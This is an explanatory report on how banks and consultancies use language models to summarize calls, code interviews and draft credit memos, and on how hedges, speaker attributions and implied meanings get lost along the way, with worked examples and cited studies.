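# Human review of language model outputs in lending and business strategy, and how text analysis loses nuance

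## From interview or loan file to decision: the steps and the points of review

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Banks and other lenders use LLMs to read loan applications and draft the memos that credit committees use to make decisions. Consultancies use them to analyze interviews with a client's customers, suppliers and staff before advising the client on a price or a new market. Much of the material in both trades is unstructured text (writing or transcribed speech without fixed fields), and people used to read nearly all of it. In this report, human review means that a person checks what the model wrote, before or after someone acts on it.

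Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates from all the tokens so far which one is likely to come next. It adds that token and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A summary is therefore new text rather than something looked up as in a database, and a sentence in it can read well without having any support in the original. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so for large collections developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step selects passages and the model receives only those. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* that performance may fall when documents are long, when the search misses something or when the financial vocabulary is very specialized.

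### Five jobs, one loan file and twenty interviews

The model has up to five jobs. It transcribes and summarizes, codes each passage with a label from a list called the codebook, extracts facts, scores or recommends, and drafts a memo. Two invented cases show the inputs and outputs.

A bakery with nine employees asks its bank for €150,000 to fit out a second shop. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) lists the contents of a corporate loan application at Austria's Erste Bank: customer information, financial statements, the purpose of the loan, details of the collateral, risk assessments and the account manager's comments. The bakery's file contains less of the same material, plus a recorded call with the owner.

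- **Summarizing.** Forty minutes of audio go in. Speech recognition, often a separate program, produces a transcript, and the model cuts it to half a page. About a hotel that may buy bread every morning, the owner said "we more or less have the contract, I think they'll sign in spring". The summary has "The owner expects a hotel contract in spring."
- **Coding.** The summary, the loan officer's notes and the owner's letter go in, with a codebook that includes "past arrears", "family support" and "new revenue". Labelled passages come out. The hotel gets "new revenue".
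- **Extracting.** Tax returns, bank statements, the lease and the labelled passages go in. A table comes out, with turnover, debts, rent and any covenants, which are promises in a loan contract such as keeping a financial ratio above a floor. One row has "hotel contract: yes, from spring".
- **Scoring or recommending.** The table goes in and a risk grade or a recommendation comes out. Many lenders leave the grade to a credit-scoring model, a statistical program that estimates the probability of default from numbers, and use the LLM at most to check the file against the bank's lending policy.
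- **Drafting.** Everything so far goes in, and several pages in the bank's house format come out. They include the sentence "Sales will rise from spring, when deliveries to a hotel begin."

In the second case, a consultancy interviews twenty distributors about a manufacturer's plan to raise prices by 5%. One says, "I'd probably stay, but ask me again after the summer." The model summarizes each transcript and codes this answer as "would stay". It extracts contract dates and purchase volumes, counts fourteen distributors as "would stay", recommends going ahead, and drafts a slide titled "Distributors will accept the increase". The client's board sees the slide.

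A lender can check its work against outcomes more easily than the consultancy can. The lender eventually learns whether each loan it made was repaid, and can compare that result with its memo. If some distributors leave a year later, the consultancy will find it hard to tell whether the coding was wrong or the market changed.

### Soft information

The hotel contract, with its "more or less", is an example of soft information, which is what a lender learns about a borrower that is hard to put in a number. Other examples are the reason for an old lawsuit and the likelihood that a brother-in-law would put in money in a bad year. Turnover or a missed payment means roughly the same thing to whoever reads it, but soft information depends much more on who collected it and how. An officer who has visited the shop twice knows how the owner sounded, and only part of that gets into the notes.

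Lenders pay for loan officers to visit small firms because financial figures alone are a poor way to tell these firms apart. Accounts arrive late and cover few years. Two bakeries can have the same ratios and the same lawsuit on record, even though one owner refused to pay for a faulty oven and the other had run out of cash. A lender that can't tell them apart risks a bad approval, lending to someone who defaults, or a wrong rejection, refusing someone who would have repaid. The visits are worth their cost only if what the officer learned reaches the person who decides with its meaning intact.

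A similar problem arises with larger borrowers. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, point out that executives' comments, economic news and analysts' reports are mostly free text, which traditional credit methods, built on ratios and payment histories, leave out. Much of the appeal of LLMs in lending is that they can read everything in the file at little cost. But they may not preserve its meaning, and fewer people will have read the original when an LLM can read it for them.

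### What banks hand over and what they keep

Mao and colleagues describe lending support in which the LLM pulls data from tax forms, bank statements and pay stubs, summarizes what borrowers write about themselves, notes missing documents, and drafts credit memos and, after the loan is made, monitoring notes. It does not serve as the credit-scoring model. In a survey by IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, and McKinsey (2025), institutions were already giving priority to underwriting support such as synthesizing documents and drafting memos.

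*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of such a tool, based on a pilot at an unnamed global bank. Analysts uploaded company filings, brokers' research and the bank's own "spreads" (financial statements re-entered in a standard layout). The platform drafted one of the memo's 13 sections at a time, with citations in the text. The analyst edited the draft, and a further step compared it with the items that credit policy requires.

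People still make most of the decisions. Accounting advisers interviewed for *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) said that banks use AI for routine work on a loan file, such as refreshing a credit score, updating a property's value and matching terms across documents. People still decide how much money to set aside for loans that may go bad, largely because the bank must be able to explain that figure to auditors and regulators. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that none of the 13 European banks that took part, between May and August 2025, used generative AI for credit scoring, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. They used credit-scoring models based on established machine-learning methods to support the staff who made the decisions, although some banks automated decisions on small retail loans. All of this is based on the banks' own descriptions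 of what they do.

Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. They use generative AI mainly for IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. In the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of financial firms were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting. That figure combines credit-scoring models and LLMs, so it doesn't show how many firms use LLMs in any part of a credit decision.

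Trade reporting from the autumn suggests that the tools are moving closer to the decision. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without having updated their own rules. *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a pilot at a Pennsylvania bank where the usual wait was 30 to 60 days. The time saved may well come from the hours that people spend reading the file.

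### Where a person can step in

A lender can put a reviewer at three points: before the decision, on a sample of files afterwards, or on appeal.

Review before the decision is the only kind that can stop a particular bad loan. It is also the most expensive, so lenders look for ways to send the reviewer only part of the material. Voboril's prototype at Erste Bank, for example, turned a 50-page lending policy into 36 rules, and a model (Claude Opus 4.8) then checked 11 real applications against each rule. The model marked 290 of the 396 checks as compliant and flagged the other 106: 41 policy exceptions, 38 breaches, 25 cases of missing information and 2 requests for manual review. A reviewer who reads only the flagged checks will miss any mistakes in the other 290, nearly three quarters of the total.

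The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these files, and the prototype marked 11. In one of the two misses, the application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan. The model failed to identify which loan they belonged to and did not flag that the new loan had none. The prototype requested manual review twice, both times about other rules. It also found exceptions that people had overlooked, including missing collateral, and it tended to flag too much rather than too little. Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

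Another way to choose which outputs people review is to measure the model's uncertainty. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes this for small-business loans. For the best of the small, now dated models it tested, an output is accepted without expert review if its entropy is below 0.164 and its perplexity is below 47.824. Otherwise it goes to an expert. Both measures rise when the model spreads its probability over many possible words, so this method doesn't catch sentences that the model misreads with confidence.

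Even a reviewer who sees every file will miss things, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without the checking one would otherwise do. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer as one more component whose performance needs measuring. Their approximation is

errors that reach the decision ≈ model's error rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate).

If 4 sentences in a 200-sentence memo lack support and the analyst catches half of them, the other 2 go to the committee. A bank that halves review time to save money may well lower the catch rate, and it can use the formula to estimate how many more unsupported sentences would then reach the committee. The pilot bank had not measured its analysts' catch rate, which is the most important number in the formula.

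Checking a sample afterwards comes too late for the loans in it, but it can show how often the process goes wrong. A bank that expects about 85% of items to be right must grade about 196 of them to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This follows from the standard formula that Ali and colleagues use, n ≥ z²p(1 − p)/δ², with z = 1.96, p = 0.85 and δ = 0.05. The bank needs more items if some come from the same memo, because those tend to go wrong together. A bank that samples only the loans it made will miss wrong rejections, and rejected applicants get no chance to show that they would have repaid.

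Appeals miss the opposite errors, since no borrower complains about a bad approval. They also depend on the applicant noticing the error, which is hard for someone who has never seen the memo. Some lenders still rely heavily on appeals. The ECB found that banks understood "human in the loop" in different ways, and some took it to mean only explaining a decision to a customer who asked. Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks* similarly contrasts traditional banks, where the credit committee provides oversight, with fintech lenders, which decide in minutes and often limit oversight to escalated cases. Law and supervisors set minimum requirements for some of these decisions. Strategy work usually has no appeal stage. The distributor who said "ask me again after the summer" will not find out that the slide counts this as a yes unless the consultancy sends the summary back for correction.

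### How an early error becomes a fact

By the time the bakery's memo reaches the credit committee, "more or less" and "I think" are gone. No single change was outrageous. The summary dropped a hedge, the table allowed only yes or no, and the draft turned a table row into a sentence about sales. That sentence looks the same on the page as the audited turnover, so the committee has no particular reason to doubt it, and an error made early in the process reaches the committee as if it were fact.

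Experiments with chains of models show the same pattern. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), a test of document search for journalists, wrong statements in the intermediate reports passed unchanged into the final one because the system had no step that could correct them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured the problem in financial analysis. Without checking, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end of the chain. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, because earlier steps had already turned checkable figures into confident narrative and discarded the information a checker would need. The chance that an error went undetected rose from 24.6% to 89.3% as the text moved along the chain.

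Adding steps can make results worse. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) compared ways of extracting data from farming research, and asking the model directly generally worked better than more elaborate set-ups. One set-up began by splitting each paper into tagged blocks of evidence, much as coding splits up an interview, and sometimes lost the context. Another carried mistakes from its first pass into later passes, and produced fifteen records for a paper that contained two.

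The errors a reviewer can catch depend largely on whether they see the source or only the model's output. A careful reviewer with only the output can catch bad arithmetic, contradictions and implausible statements, but not a hedge the model dropped or a passage it ignored. A reviewer with the source can find both, given enough time, and good design reduces the time needed. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes a system that extracted values from old laboratory reports at the drug companies Bayer and Roche. The system returned each value with the exact text behind it, the page number and the name of the report section. This sped up the checking and let the curators see when the model had looked in the wrong section. It would help less with omissions, because the system gives no location for text the model left out.

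The source a reviewer checks may itself be secondhand. Bank staff write the loan application, so a reviewer at Erste Bank who opens it to check the model is reading an account manager's version of what the borrower said. In the bakery's case, only the recording has the owner's own words, and listening to it takes forty minutes, which is a long time to spend checking one sentence about a hotel.

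## What summaries change in interviews and meetings

The sentence about the hotel in the bakery's memo lost two hedges, which are words or phrases that limit a speaker's commitment, such as "more or less" and "I think". Summaries also change speech in other ways, and several of these changes can happen in one call.

In this invented example, a firm that makes wooden pallets asks its bank for €400,000 to buy a second production line. The owner and her finance manager talk to a loan officer on a recorded call, and a model summarizes the call. The credit analyst reads only the summary.

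| On the call | In the summary | What the analyst wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, on a contract with a supermarket chain: "They've more or less said yes, unless the new buyer changes things." | "The supermarket contract is secured." | The sales are certain enough to count toward repayment. |
| Owner, on its value: "A few hundred thousand a year, something like that." | "The contract is worth €300,000 a year." | The figure comes from a document. |
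| Finance manager: "I wouldn't order the machine until it's in writing." | "The owner will not order the machine until the contract is in writing." | The owner is cautious. |
| Owner: "We might take on two people in the autumn, if it comes off." | "The company will hire two people in the autumn." | The firm has decided to expand. |
| Owner: "We left our old bank last year." | "The company changed banks last year to reduce its fees." | There is no need to ask whether the old bank cut its credit. |
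| Owner: "We're all square with the tax office." | "The company has no tax arrears." | Somebody has checked. |
| The officer asks whether the owner's brother would guarantee the loan. Owner: "He's just bought a house." | "The owner's brother has recently bought a house." | The brother has property and could back the loan. |

The contract matters most, and the owner qualified her statement about it in three ways. The customer has only *said* yes, the yes is "more or less", and a new buyer could change it. "Buyer" might mean a new purchasing manager at the chain, who may want a lower price, or a company that is taking over the chain and has its own pallet supplier. An analyst who read only "secured" would not know to ask which she meant.

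Suppose the firm has €70,000 a year available for loan payments without the contract, the payments come to €90,000 a year, and the firm keeps 15% of the contract's value. The bank wants available cash to be at least 1.2 times the payments. With the summary's figure of €300,000, the ratio is (70,000 + 0.15 × 300,000) / 90,000 ≈ 1.28, and the loan passes. If "a few hundred thousand" turns out to be €200,000, the ratio is 1.11. If the new buyer cancels, it is 0.78. An analyst who relies on the summary can therefore recommend a loan that the firm can't repay, even if the arithmetic is correct.

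### Dropped hedges

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original),

which is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain. Nobody can read c off a text directly, so a second model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each pair without knowing which text was the original and judged which one sounded more certain. Its verdicts followed the average of 129 human raters more closely than a typical single rater did. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, however (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages that follow are rough.

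The test used sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The radiology sentences are probably the better guide to a loan file, because each describes one particular case and at least half contain a hedge or similar wording. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased them, it made 16.2% of them more certain and 2.8% less certain. The figures were 17.4% and 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 15.5% and 3.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But when GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, it lowered their certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

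The rates were much lower for whole radiology reports, where five smaller or older models changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of the sentences. Even a rate this low matters when a loan depends on one sentence. Belem and colleagues treat this result as initial evidence because they had not checked the longer comparisons against human raters in the same way.

Repeated rewriting can overstate certainty further. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. With the scientific sentences, nearly all of the change came in the first rewrite. The text in a loan file also passes through several steps, such as a summary, coding and a draft memo, although each step is a different task.

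These were written texts, and people hedge differently when they talk. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small 2024 model, Qwen2 7B, to shorten transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "kind of" and "I feel that", became much rarer, while formal ones, such as "it is considered that", became somewhat more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries sounded flatter than the speech, not more assertive. A reviewer who skims a summary for signs of caution may find a "possibly" and wrongly conclude that the speaker's own conversational hedges, such as "more or less", are still there.

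The change affected another model's conclusions. It classified 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. With the summaries, it also wrongly rejected fewer of the 10 sound videos, 2 instead of 6, so the summaries seem to have made all the videos look more trustworthy. The sample is small, and one person assigned all the labels.

Wake and colleagues also tried having a model pick out relevant sentences and keep their original wording. This left the hedges nearly unchanged, but in the eight videos they checked, the model picked only 192 of 845 relevant sentences. A lender who quoted the borrower word for word would keep "more or less" in the sentences that make it into the file.

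### Speakers, quantities and decisions

Several of the other changes on the pallet maker's call also turn up in a Microsoft study of meeting assistants, which answer questions about a transcript. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tried to find as many failures as they could. One model plans which kind of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. Another reads the transcript and writes a question that a participant might ask. The assistant answers, and an evaluator given only the transcript, the question and the answer scores the answer from 1 to 5 on faithfulness and on completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure. The planner is given the scores, but never the transcript, and focuses the next round on the kinds of question the assistant answered poorly.

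GPT-5.2 did all of this work. The assistants under test were GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each was asked up to 200 questions about each of 20 transcripts from product design meetings, research groups and parliamentary sessions. The search found 1,049 failures, and all but one fit one of eight types.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3% | Gave a vague remark one definite meaning |
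| Unjustified quantification | 16.9% | Gave an exact count or complete list without support |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0% | Gave a remark to the wrong person |
| Overstated finality | 13.4% | Reported a tentative discussion as a decision |
| Fabricated action items | 10.4% | Invented tasks, or who would do them and when |
| False order of events | 8.6% | Invented or reversed who or what came first |
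| Mischaracterized intent | 4.0% | Supplied or distorted someone's reasons |
| Unsupported list of participants | 3.3% | Named or counted the people involved without support |

These percentages are shares of the failures that the search found, not error rates. Overconfident paraphrasing made up 27.3% of those failures, not 27.3% of all answers. Invented tasks appeared in roughly 0.8 of every 100 answers from GPT-5.2-chat, the stronger model, and 1.5 of every 100 from GPT-4.1 mini. They made up a larger share of GPT-5.2-chat's failures (15.8%, compared with 9.9% for GPT-4.1 mini), but GPT-5.2-chat failed on only 5.2% of its questions, while GPT-4.1 mini failed on 15.3%.

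The planner searched for hard questions, so the 5.2% is not an everyday error rate either. In a separate comparison on five transcripts, the full search produced failures on 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when the kind of reasoning was chosen at random. Ordinary users may ask easier questions than either method produced.

Khairy and colleagues tested the evaluator by planting 239 errors in correct answers. It caught 219 of them, including 93 of 95 swapped speakers but only 44 of 56 altered numbers. The study may therefore have missed some wrong figures, which are among the most damaging errors in a loan file. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about the informal design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people take turns. A call with a business owner is probably more like a design meeting.

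Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, tested summaries rather than answers to questions. The team, from the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One, had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, summarize 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant. Annotators then looked for ten types of error. Five concern the conversation as a whole:

- turns in the wrong order
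- turns left out
- remarks given to the wrong speaker
- assumptions about a speaker's identity, such as gender
- viewpoint distortion, which means presenting what a speaker said as a fact

The other five concern what is inside a turn:

- items linked wrongly
- changed meaning, which includes exaggeration and questions that become statements
- invented remarks
- added explanations
- missing details

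At least one error other than an omission or a viewpoint distortion appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. The standard was strict, and most types of error affected only about one sentence per summary, so this doesn't mean that most of the text was wrong.

Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. Ramnath and colleagues consider it acceptable in casual chat but a problem when a client talks to a bank's agent. In the pallet maker's case, an analyst who reads "The owner said the company has no tax arrears" knows to check, while one who reads "The company has no tax arrears" may assume that somebody already has. This error tended to come at the start of a summary, because people often began by explaining why they wanted something, as borrowers do. The turns the model left out came mostly from the middle of the conversation, and the explanations it added came mostly at the end.

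The same team tested whether other models could find the errors. GPT-5 detected viewpoint distortion with a balanced accuracy of 78%, where guessing gives 50%. For changed meaning, its score was only 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 52%. A second model might therefore flag the sentence about tax arrears but miss the one about the secured contract. The annotators were fairly strict about changed meaning, which could explain part of the gap.

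Attributing remarks to the right person is harder when a system starts from audio instead of a transcript with names. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OSynth* at Otter.ai, a company that sells meeting notes. They generated meetings of invented organizations, with synthetic voices, so they knew who had agreed to do what. From the audio alone, a system built on OpenAI models, with GPT-5.5 writing the notes, assigned 48.5% of the tasks to the right person. With voice samples, names, slides and emails, it reached 69.0%. A Gemini system went from 6.9% to 63.0%, but under a stricter scoring rule, so the two systems' results aren't comparable.

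The notes from earlier meetings helped very little on their own. The OpenAI system first wrote Devon Ashby's first name as "Bevan", then as "Devin" when it had the earlier notes, and got it right only when it had the other material. A bank usually knows who will be on a call and can give the system their names beforehand, and participants can correct speaker labels during the meeting. In the pallet maker's case, a wrong label would hide a disagreement, because the finance manager doesn't want to order the machine yet and the owner may want to.

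### From a few cases to a general rule

Suppose the owner also says, "Three of our bigger customers paid late this spring." If a summary shortens this to "Customers pay late," it implies that all of them do so regularly. The analyst may then rate the whole firm lower for a problem that has already passed.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity ("patients benefit" instead of a number of patients in a trial), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For 100 medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with summaries by experts. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization.

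Odds are p / (1 − p), so an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that the models were 4.85 times as likely to generalize. If experts generalized in 30% of their summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 68%. The figure covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, as they were in 2024 and early 2025. Claude models did better, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalized. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 of 100 summaries of medical abstracts when only 20 of the abstracts did, so a larger sample might well have shown a significant difference.

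Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a broad generalization. More specific instructions may work better. When Belem and colleagues told newer models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with certainty altered in either direction fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency toward overconfidence.

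Stronger models do not clearly avoid this problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. For questions from newly accepted papers, the models described 43 earlier papers as answering the question fully or almost fully, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Searching the literature differs from summarizing a call, but the result is relevant because the models could distinguish a close match from a loose one and still blurred the difference in an ordinary answer. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but had a larger gap between that judgment and what they wrote.

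People lose nuance as well. In Belem and colleagues' material, human-written news versions of scientific findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five main models, though the journalists had more context and other aims. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries scored 80.8 out of 100 for faithfulness on meetings and 76.9 on media interviews. They scored only 15.1 and 17.7 for completeness, and did worse overall than the weakest small model. Some of that may be because people keep their summaries short.

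A bank that went back to handwritten notes would therefore not necessarily get a fuller or more accurate file, but the analyst could ask the note-taker, who had been on the call, what "secured" meant.

### What speakers imply

The brother's house poses a different problem. The summary repeats the owner's words correctly but loses their latent meaning, which is what they imply without saying it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners work out such meaning by assuming the speaker is cooperating, so they take a reply that doesn't seem to answer the question as an indirect answer. When the officer asks about a guarantee and hears about a house, she concludes that the brother's money is tied up and that the answer is probably no. The analyst, who doesn't see her question, learns only that the brother owns property, which seems to count in the loan's favor.

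*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested models from 2024 with 520 questions about what a speaker meant, including 125 on irony and 100 on indirect speech. The models included GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published; Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training); and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with as few as 7 or 8 billion.

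GPT-4o scored below people on irony until the researchers added a short account of a theory such as Grice's to the prompt, which raised its score to the human level. Gains were smaller on indirect speech, which here means indirect requests, such as remarking on the cold to get someone to close a window. The test doesn't show how well the models recognize an indirect refusal. Over all the questions, adding Grice's theory to the prompt raised phi-4's score by 9.6 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 3.2.

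Later results suggest that model size still matters. In *DRInQ* (2026), a test of what listeners infer in conversation, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, got 41% right with a plain prompt and 73% with prompts that led it through the inference. The larger GPT-5 mini went from 71% to 81%, and the older GPT-4o reached 82%. All three scored below the average human annotator. A lender with thousands of calls to process has a reason to pick a small, cheap model, and the prompt makes the most difference with such models.

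Having a model reason at length before it answers may not help. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that reasoning pushes models toward the literal reading of words such as "some". If an owner says that some of the partners have agreed, most listeners understand that not all of them have, although the sentence would be literally true if they all had. The tests included GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The results for Claude were mixed, however. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the everyday reading ("not all") more often in yes-or-no questions and less often when it had three options. Claude Opus 4.8 shifted slightly toward the everyday reading in yes-or-no questions and did not change when it had three options.

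The same paper cites results for a small model, Qwen3 8B, whose accuracy varied widely with the test material. Without reasoning, the model recognized every case in which a word like "some" implied "not all". On implied meanings from natural conversation, it got 42% right without reasoning and 38% with it. A model that passes a test of constructed examples may still do badly on a recorded call.

In all of these tests, researchers ask the model directly what a speaker meant. A request for a summary doesn't include that question, so a model that would choose the right answer in a test may still report only what the speaker literally said, much as Zyskind's models left their own judgments out of ordinary answers. A safer summary would keep the question and the reply together: "Asked whether her brother would guarantee the loan, the owner answered that he had just bought a house." The analyst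 can then draw the inference or call the owner. A summary that reads "The brother will not guarantee the loan" would infer too much, since the owner might have meant that her brother now has a house to offer as security.

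## Sorting interview passages into themes

A summary can include both the officer's question about a guarantee and the owner's answer that her brother has just bought a house. Coding replaces the exchange with a label such as "family support", or leaves it out. But people can count labels, and a board that won't read twenty interviews can read "14 of 20 distributors would stay" on a slide. If the labels are wrong, the count is wrong too, and the board can't tell from the slide.

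### How coding works

In the consultancy's case, about a manufacturer's plan to raise prices by 5%, coding has five steps:

1. The consultants write a codebook, which gives each label a definition and rules about what to include. "Would leave", for example, might cover any distributor who would move some purchases to another supplier because of the 5% increase, but not threats about a larger one.
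2. Someone picks out the passages that matter. A passage may be a sentence, an answer or a whole paragraph.
3. A coder gives each passage one or more labels.
4. A second coder labels the same passages without seeing the first coder's work. The two then compare results, argue about the differences and often rewrite the definitions.
5. They group related labels into themes, the broader patterns that the client will hear about.

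Van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, coded 317 articles in this way. They gave the label "health care workers are heroes" to a sentence about the "real heroes" in hospitals and nursing homes. They grouped that label with similar ones under "external support", then combined "external support" and "internal improvements" into the theme "initial praise".

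Coders can apply an existing codebook (deductive coding) or develop one from the material (inductive coding). Consultants can write the codebook first if the client wants to know who would leave. But if the client wants to know what distributors worry about, a codebook written beforehand will leave out whatever the consultants didn't think of.

Models usually code passages better with a given codebook than when they create the codes themselves. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, cite a study of medical-education transcripts in which GPT-4o applied a codebook and agreed with human coders 96% of the time on average. When GPT-4 created the codes, 31% matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were unreasonable.

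### Cohen's kappa

A percentage of agreement can mislead, because two coders who label at random will also agree on some passages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

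Suppose a consultant and a model go through the same 100 passages and mark those in which a distributor threatens to leave.

| | Model: threat | Model: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant: threat | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Consultant: no threat | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, so p_o = 0.80. Each marks 20% of the passages, so by chance they would both mark 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of them and both leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 unmarked, which makes p_e = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. Of the 30 passages that at least one of them marks as a threat, both mark only 10. In the medical-education study, the 96% agreement came with an average kappa of 0.71.

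Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, works on the same principle and can be calculated when some labels are missing. The usual standard for alpha is stricter. Coding counts as reliable at 0.80 or above, and values from 0.67 to 0.79 support only tentative conclusions.

Two coders can agree on most passages and still have a low kappa. If they each give a rare label to 5 passages out of 100 and never choose the same ones, they still agree on 90 passages. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5, so kappa is about −0.05.

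A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture what the speakers meant. If the codebook offers only "would stay" and "would leave", two careful coders may both file "I'd probably stay, but ask me again after the summer" under "would stay", and do the same with every other conditional answer. Their kappa would be 1, but the count of fourteen would still be misleading. Coders with the same training can share a mistake, and so can two runs of the same model. Marston and colleagues add that a model may reach the human coder's label by matching a keyword, which fails when the word appears in a different context. To test validity, the consultancy would need evidence from outside the coding. It could ask the distributors whether the label is right, or look at what they buy after the increase.

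### Applying a given codebook

*Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at the British charity Tearfund. The charity codes evaluation reports to learn what difference its projects made. One expert had already picked 162 excerpts from ten reports, and the models had to label each one in three ways.

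GPT-4o agreed with the expert on themes at a kappa of 0.61 to 0.65, and GPT-4o-mini did worse. Both models reached 0.91 to 0.95 on sentiment, which here meant whether an excerpt described a positive change, a negative change or neither. Neither model got above 0.01 on whether an excerpt gave evidence of impact. An uneven split between yes and no could explain part of that, as in the rare-label example, but Tearfund's staff thought another reason was that evaluators document impact in many different ways, with no common standard. A lender might see a similar pattern if it asked a model whether an owner sounds optimistic and then whether anything in the file supports the optimism.

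These figures don't cover the second step of coding, choosing excerpts, because the expert had already done it. When GPT-4o had to find excerpts in the full reports, only 41% of its choices matched the expert's, and it found 53% of the expert's excerpts. It mostly erred by choosing too much. Staff judged about 8 of its 23 excerpts from one new report and 9 of its 19 from another to be irrelevant. The expert expected checking the output to use up much of the time saved.

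Newer models also label too much. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the human codebook to 31 of the Dutch articles. The two human coders agreed at an alpha of 0.703, while agreement with the main human coder was 0.487 for GPT-5 and 0.507 for Gemini. GPT-5 applied 181 labels and Gemini applied 183, compared with 138 for the human coder. GPT-5 used the label "nurses are (emotionally) exhausted" 38 times, Gemini 27 times and the human coder 16 times. Both models gave this label to a sentence in which a hospital spokesperson said that processing the paperwork would be "all hands on deck".

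Some of this gap may come from the way coders divide the text. A person may mark three sentences as one passage where a model marks each sentence separately, and the software records a disagreement even if they understood the text in the same way. The researchers also think the models labelled a concept wherever it appeared, while the human labelled it only where it mattered to the article. The consultancy could limit these problems by counting distributors instead of passages, so that a distributor who mentions delivery times in nine passages counts once. That won't help if the model's extra labels fall mainly on one group of speakers.

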